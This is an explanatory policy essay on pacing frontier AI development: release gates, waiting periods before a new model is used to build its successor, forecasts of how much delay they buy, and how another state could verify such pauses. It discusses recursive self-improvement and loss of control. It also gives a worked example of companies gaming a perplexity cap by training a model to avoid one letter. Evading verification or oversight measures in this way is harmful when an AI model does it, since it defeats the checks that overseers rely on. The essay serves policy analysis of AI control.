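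The order also reached Americans only because the company couldn't check nationality. Otherwise it could have kept serving them, and its American staff could have kept using the model to build the next one. If A can block a model without publishing its criteria, B also can't tell whether the decision was about safety or politics, or why A let another model through. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over limits on military and surveillance use, and criticises the government for applying export controls to a firm it disfavoured.

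The EU's power has a clearer legal basis in the AI Act, but the Commission must build a case before using it. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to cut off services that break online safety law, but that law deals with harmful content, not with whether a model could help design a weapon.

China already has something close to a release gate. Under rules in force since August 2023, generative AI services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they open to the public. The process focuses on forbidden content and doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. Chinese developers still release flagship models about as often as American developers do.

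### Four ways to make a model wait

Governments can instead hold a model back until the test and the decision are finished. A *release gate* is a rule that bars a company from releasing a model, or using it for a stated purpose, until a check is done or a waiting period ends.

| Design | If the evaluator is late | Who mainly bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed waiting period | The model comes out anyway | The public, which takes on an unknown risk |
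| Gate that opens when testing is complete | The model stays unreleased | The company and its customers |
| Staged access | The first group keeps it and everyone else waits | People outside the first group |
| Limit on using the model to build the next | The company starts using it for research when the period ends | The company while it waits, then the public |

A fixed wait before release gives companies a date to plan around. It has to cover the test, which takes 21 days on the figures above, and the decision, which takes 10. A 60-day wait would leave 29 days for repairs and a retest. It would give evaluators more time for each model but would not reduce the number of models they have to test. If Anthropic held back every Opus model for 60 days, a new one would still come out every 57 days on average, each two months later than otherwise.

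If a model can't be released until testing is complete, a slow evaluator doesn't put the public at risk, but it also faces no penalty for delay. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a version of this rule in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing frontier models to aircraft, which a regulator must approve. Above a compute threshold, a qualified third party would have to test each model for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse its release. A and B could add that an overdue test passes to a second approved evaluator. That would put pressure on the first evaluator while still keeping untested models from being released, whereas OpenAI's proposal would let a model be released untested if the evaluator missed its deadline.

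Companies used staged access several times in 2026. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. The order readmitting users to Mythos 5 worked from a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A late evaluation does less damage under staged access, because the company earns some money and network defenders can start patching. But the list can favour one side. Anthropic described the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back as American ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. If A alone chose the first group, A's banks and power companies would be patching while B's waited, so the agreement should reserve places for B.

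Unlike these three designs, the fourth necessarily affects what a company does with a model internally, and it has received most of the attention since the summer.

### The calls to slow AI research

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 of them have signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask for a pause. They wanted the effort to be international because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signatory commented that pacing "works only if it is done internationally".

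Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's internal use, as well as its release, through a defined process.

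Anthropic has taken some steps without waiting for a law:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving the capabilities of future ones. It calls this an experiment.
- It has delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues.
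- It has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

The third is a restriction that lifts when a condition is met, but Anthropic itself judges when that happens. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

### How much time a short wait buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran these measures through its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the median results:

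| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The group estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive two to three days later, and this was the only effect of the delay it estimated. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because other research continues during the delay.

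Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give a similar reason for the modest effect of waiting periods. While a new model waits, researchers keep using the best one already in use, which is only slightly behind. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR measured, a model 60 days older would have a time horizon about a third shorter. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Like Lifland, they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with him is not independent evidence. All of these estimates are medians with very wide ranges.

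The real delay could easily be smaller. Lifland's figures for the longer wait are based on delaying every incremental improvement, but Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could avoid the wait by improving its model in small steps, unless the rule required each model to be compared with the last one that was delayed.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and thinks the company should stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, in which case the waits would total 12 weeks. Lifland also wants longer waits but sees some value in practising the technique.

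A waiting period can be useful even if it barely changes when superintelligence arrives, because it gives outsiders time to check the model. Sixty days is enough, but fourteen is too short even for a three-week evaluation. Under Anthropic's trial rule, a new model could therefore be used to develop its successor before outsiders had finished testing it.

### Regulatory capture and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei heads a leading AI company and is proposing how the government should regulate the industry, and a large firm can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the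 proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The details only partly support the charge. Amodei's June proposal exempts models below a compute threshold and calls for protection against political favouritism. Under the November essay's proposals, states could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm even when they had followed the rules (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The waiting period would also burden the leading companies most, and these currently include Anthropic. The criticism applies better to audits and resident evaluators, which the government could fund with a levy that rises with a company's spending on compute.

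A harder objection is that delays would cause the United States to lose ground to China. Suppose the American lead is four months, the average gap between closed and open-weight models. If a 60-day wait delayed American companies by two months and Chinese companies not at all, it would halve that lead. Amodei rejects a full pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. On shorter delays, Mowshowitz summarizes him as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can hold China back in other ways, such as tighter controls on chips.

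That may be enough to justify one short wait. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years, longer than any American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without falling behind. A joint slowdown depends on each country being able to verify that the other is slowing down.

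### Which pauses another state could verify

A ban on public release is the easiest for B to verify, because B can see a public launch. A release only to selected partners is harder to detect, though if enough of them have access, somebody will probably reveal it.

A fixed wait between training and release needs a start date that B can trust. A's company could provide one by sending B a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights on the first day. Any later change to the weights, including a repair, would restart the wait unless the two sides had agreed on exceptions.

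A training delay like Anthropic's shows up in the compute record. B's instruments could indicate that no run above a certain size took place in A's declared data centres before January. But they could not establish that the company had planned to start one in November, so A might get credit for a pause that didn't change the company's plans. The agreement should instead set a date before which no run above a stated size may begin.

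The limit on using a new model for research is the hardest of these to check, because a server does the same kind of work whether an engineer asks the model to fix a billing system or to design a better training method. Resident evaluators could read the usage logs and interview staff, but B would need its own people inside A's companies to do the same. A stricter rule would be easier to verify. For the whole period, only evaluators and a named safety team could use the model, on a separate group of machines. Inspectors could then watch those machines and the copies of the weights without judging the purpose of each request. However, the company would also lose the use of the model for harmless work.

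Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit on the models themselves, based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI better. B could measure perplexity with a sealed set of texts, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warn in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that companies could game the measure, because a model could remain very capable without using the letter Z. Suppose one fragment in 200 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to consider those fragments 100 million times less likely. The model's perplexity would rise by a factor of 10^(8/200), or about 10%, but the model would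 remain nearly as useful.

A limit on research computing may offer the best balance between being effective and being verifiable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move chips from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In the paper's example, the share spent on capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, several times the delay from Amodei's waiting period.

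B could verify part of this by limiting the network traffic between groups of chips, which would prevent large training runs. But a group could still host thousands of AI agents writing research code, and from outside this looks much like serving customers. To tell the two apart, the auditor would need to know who sent the requests.
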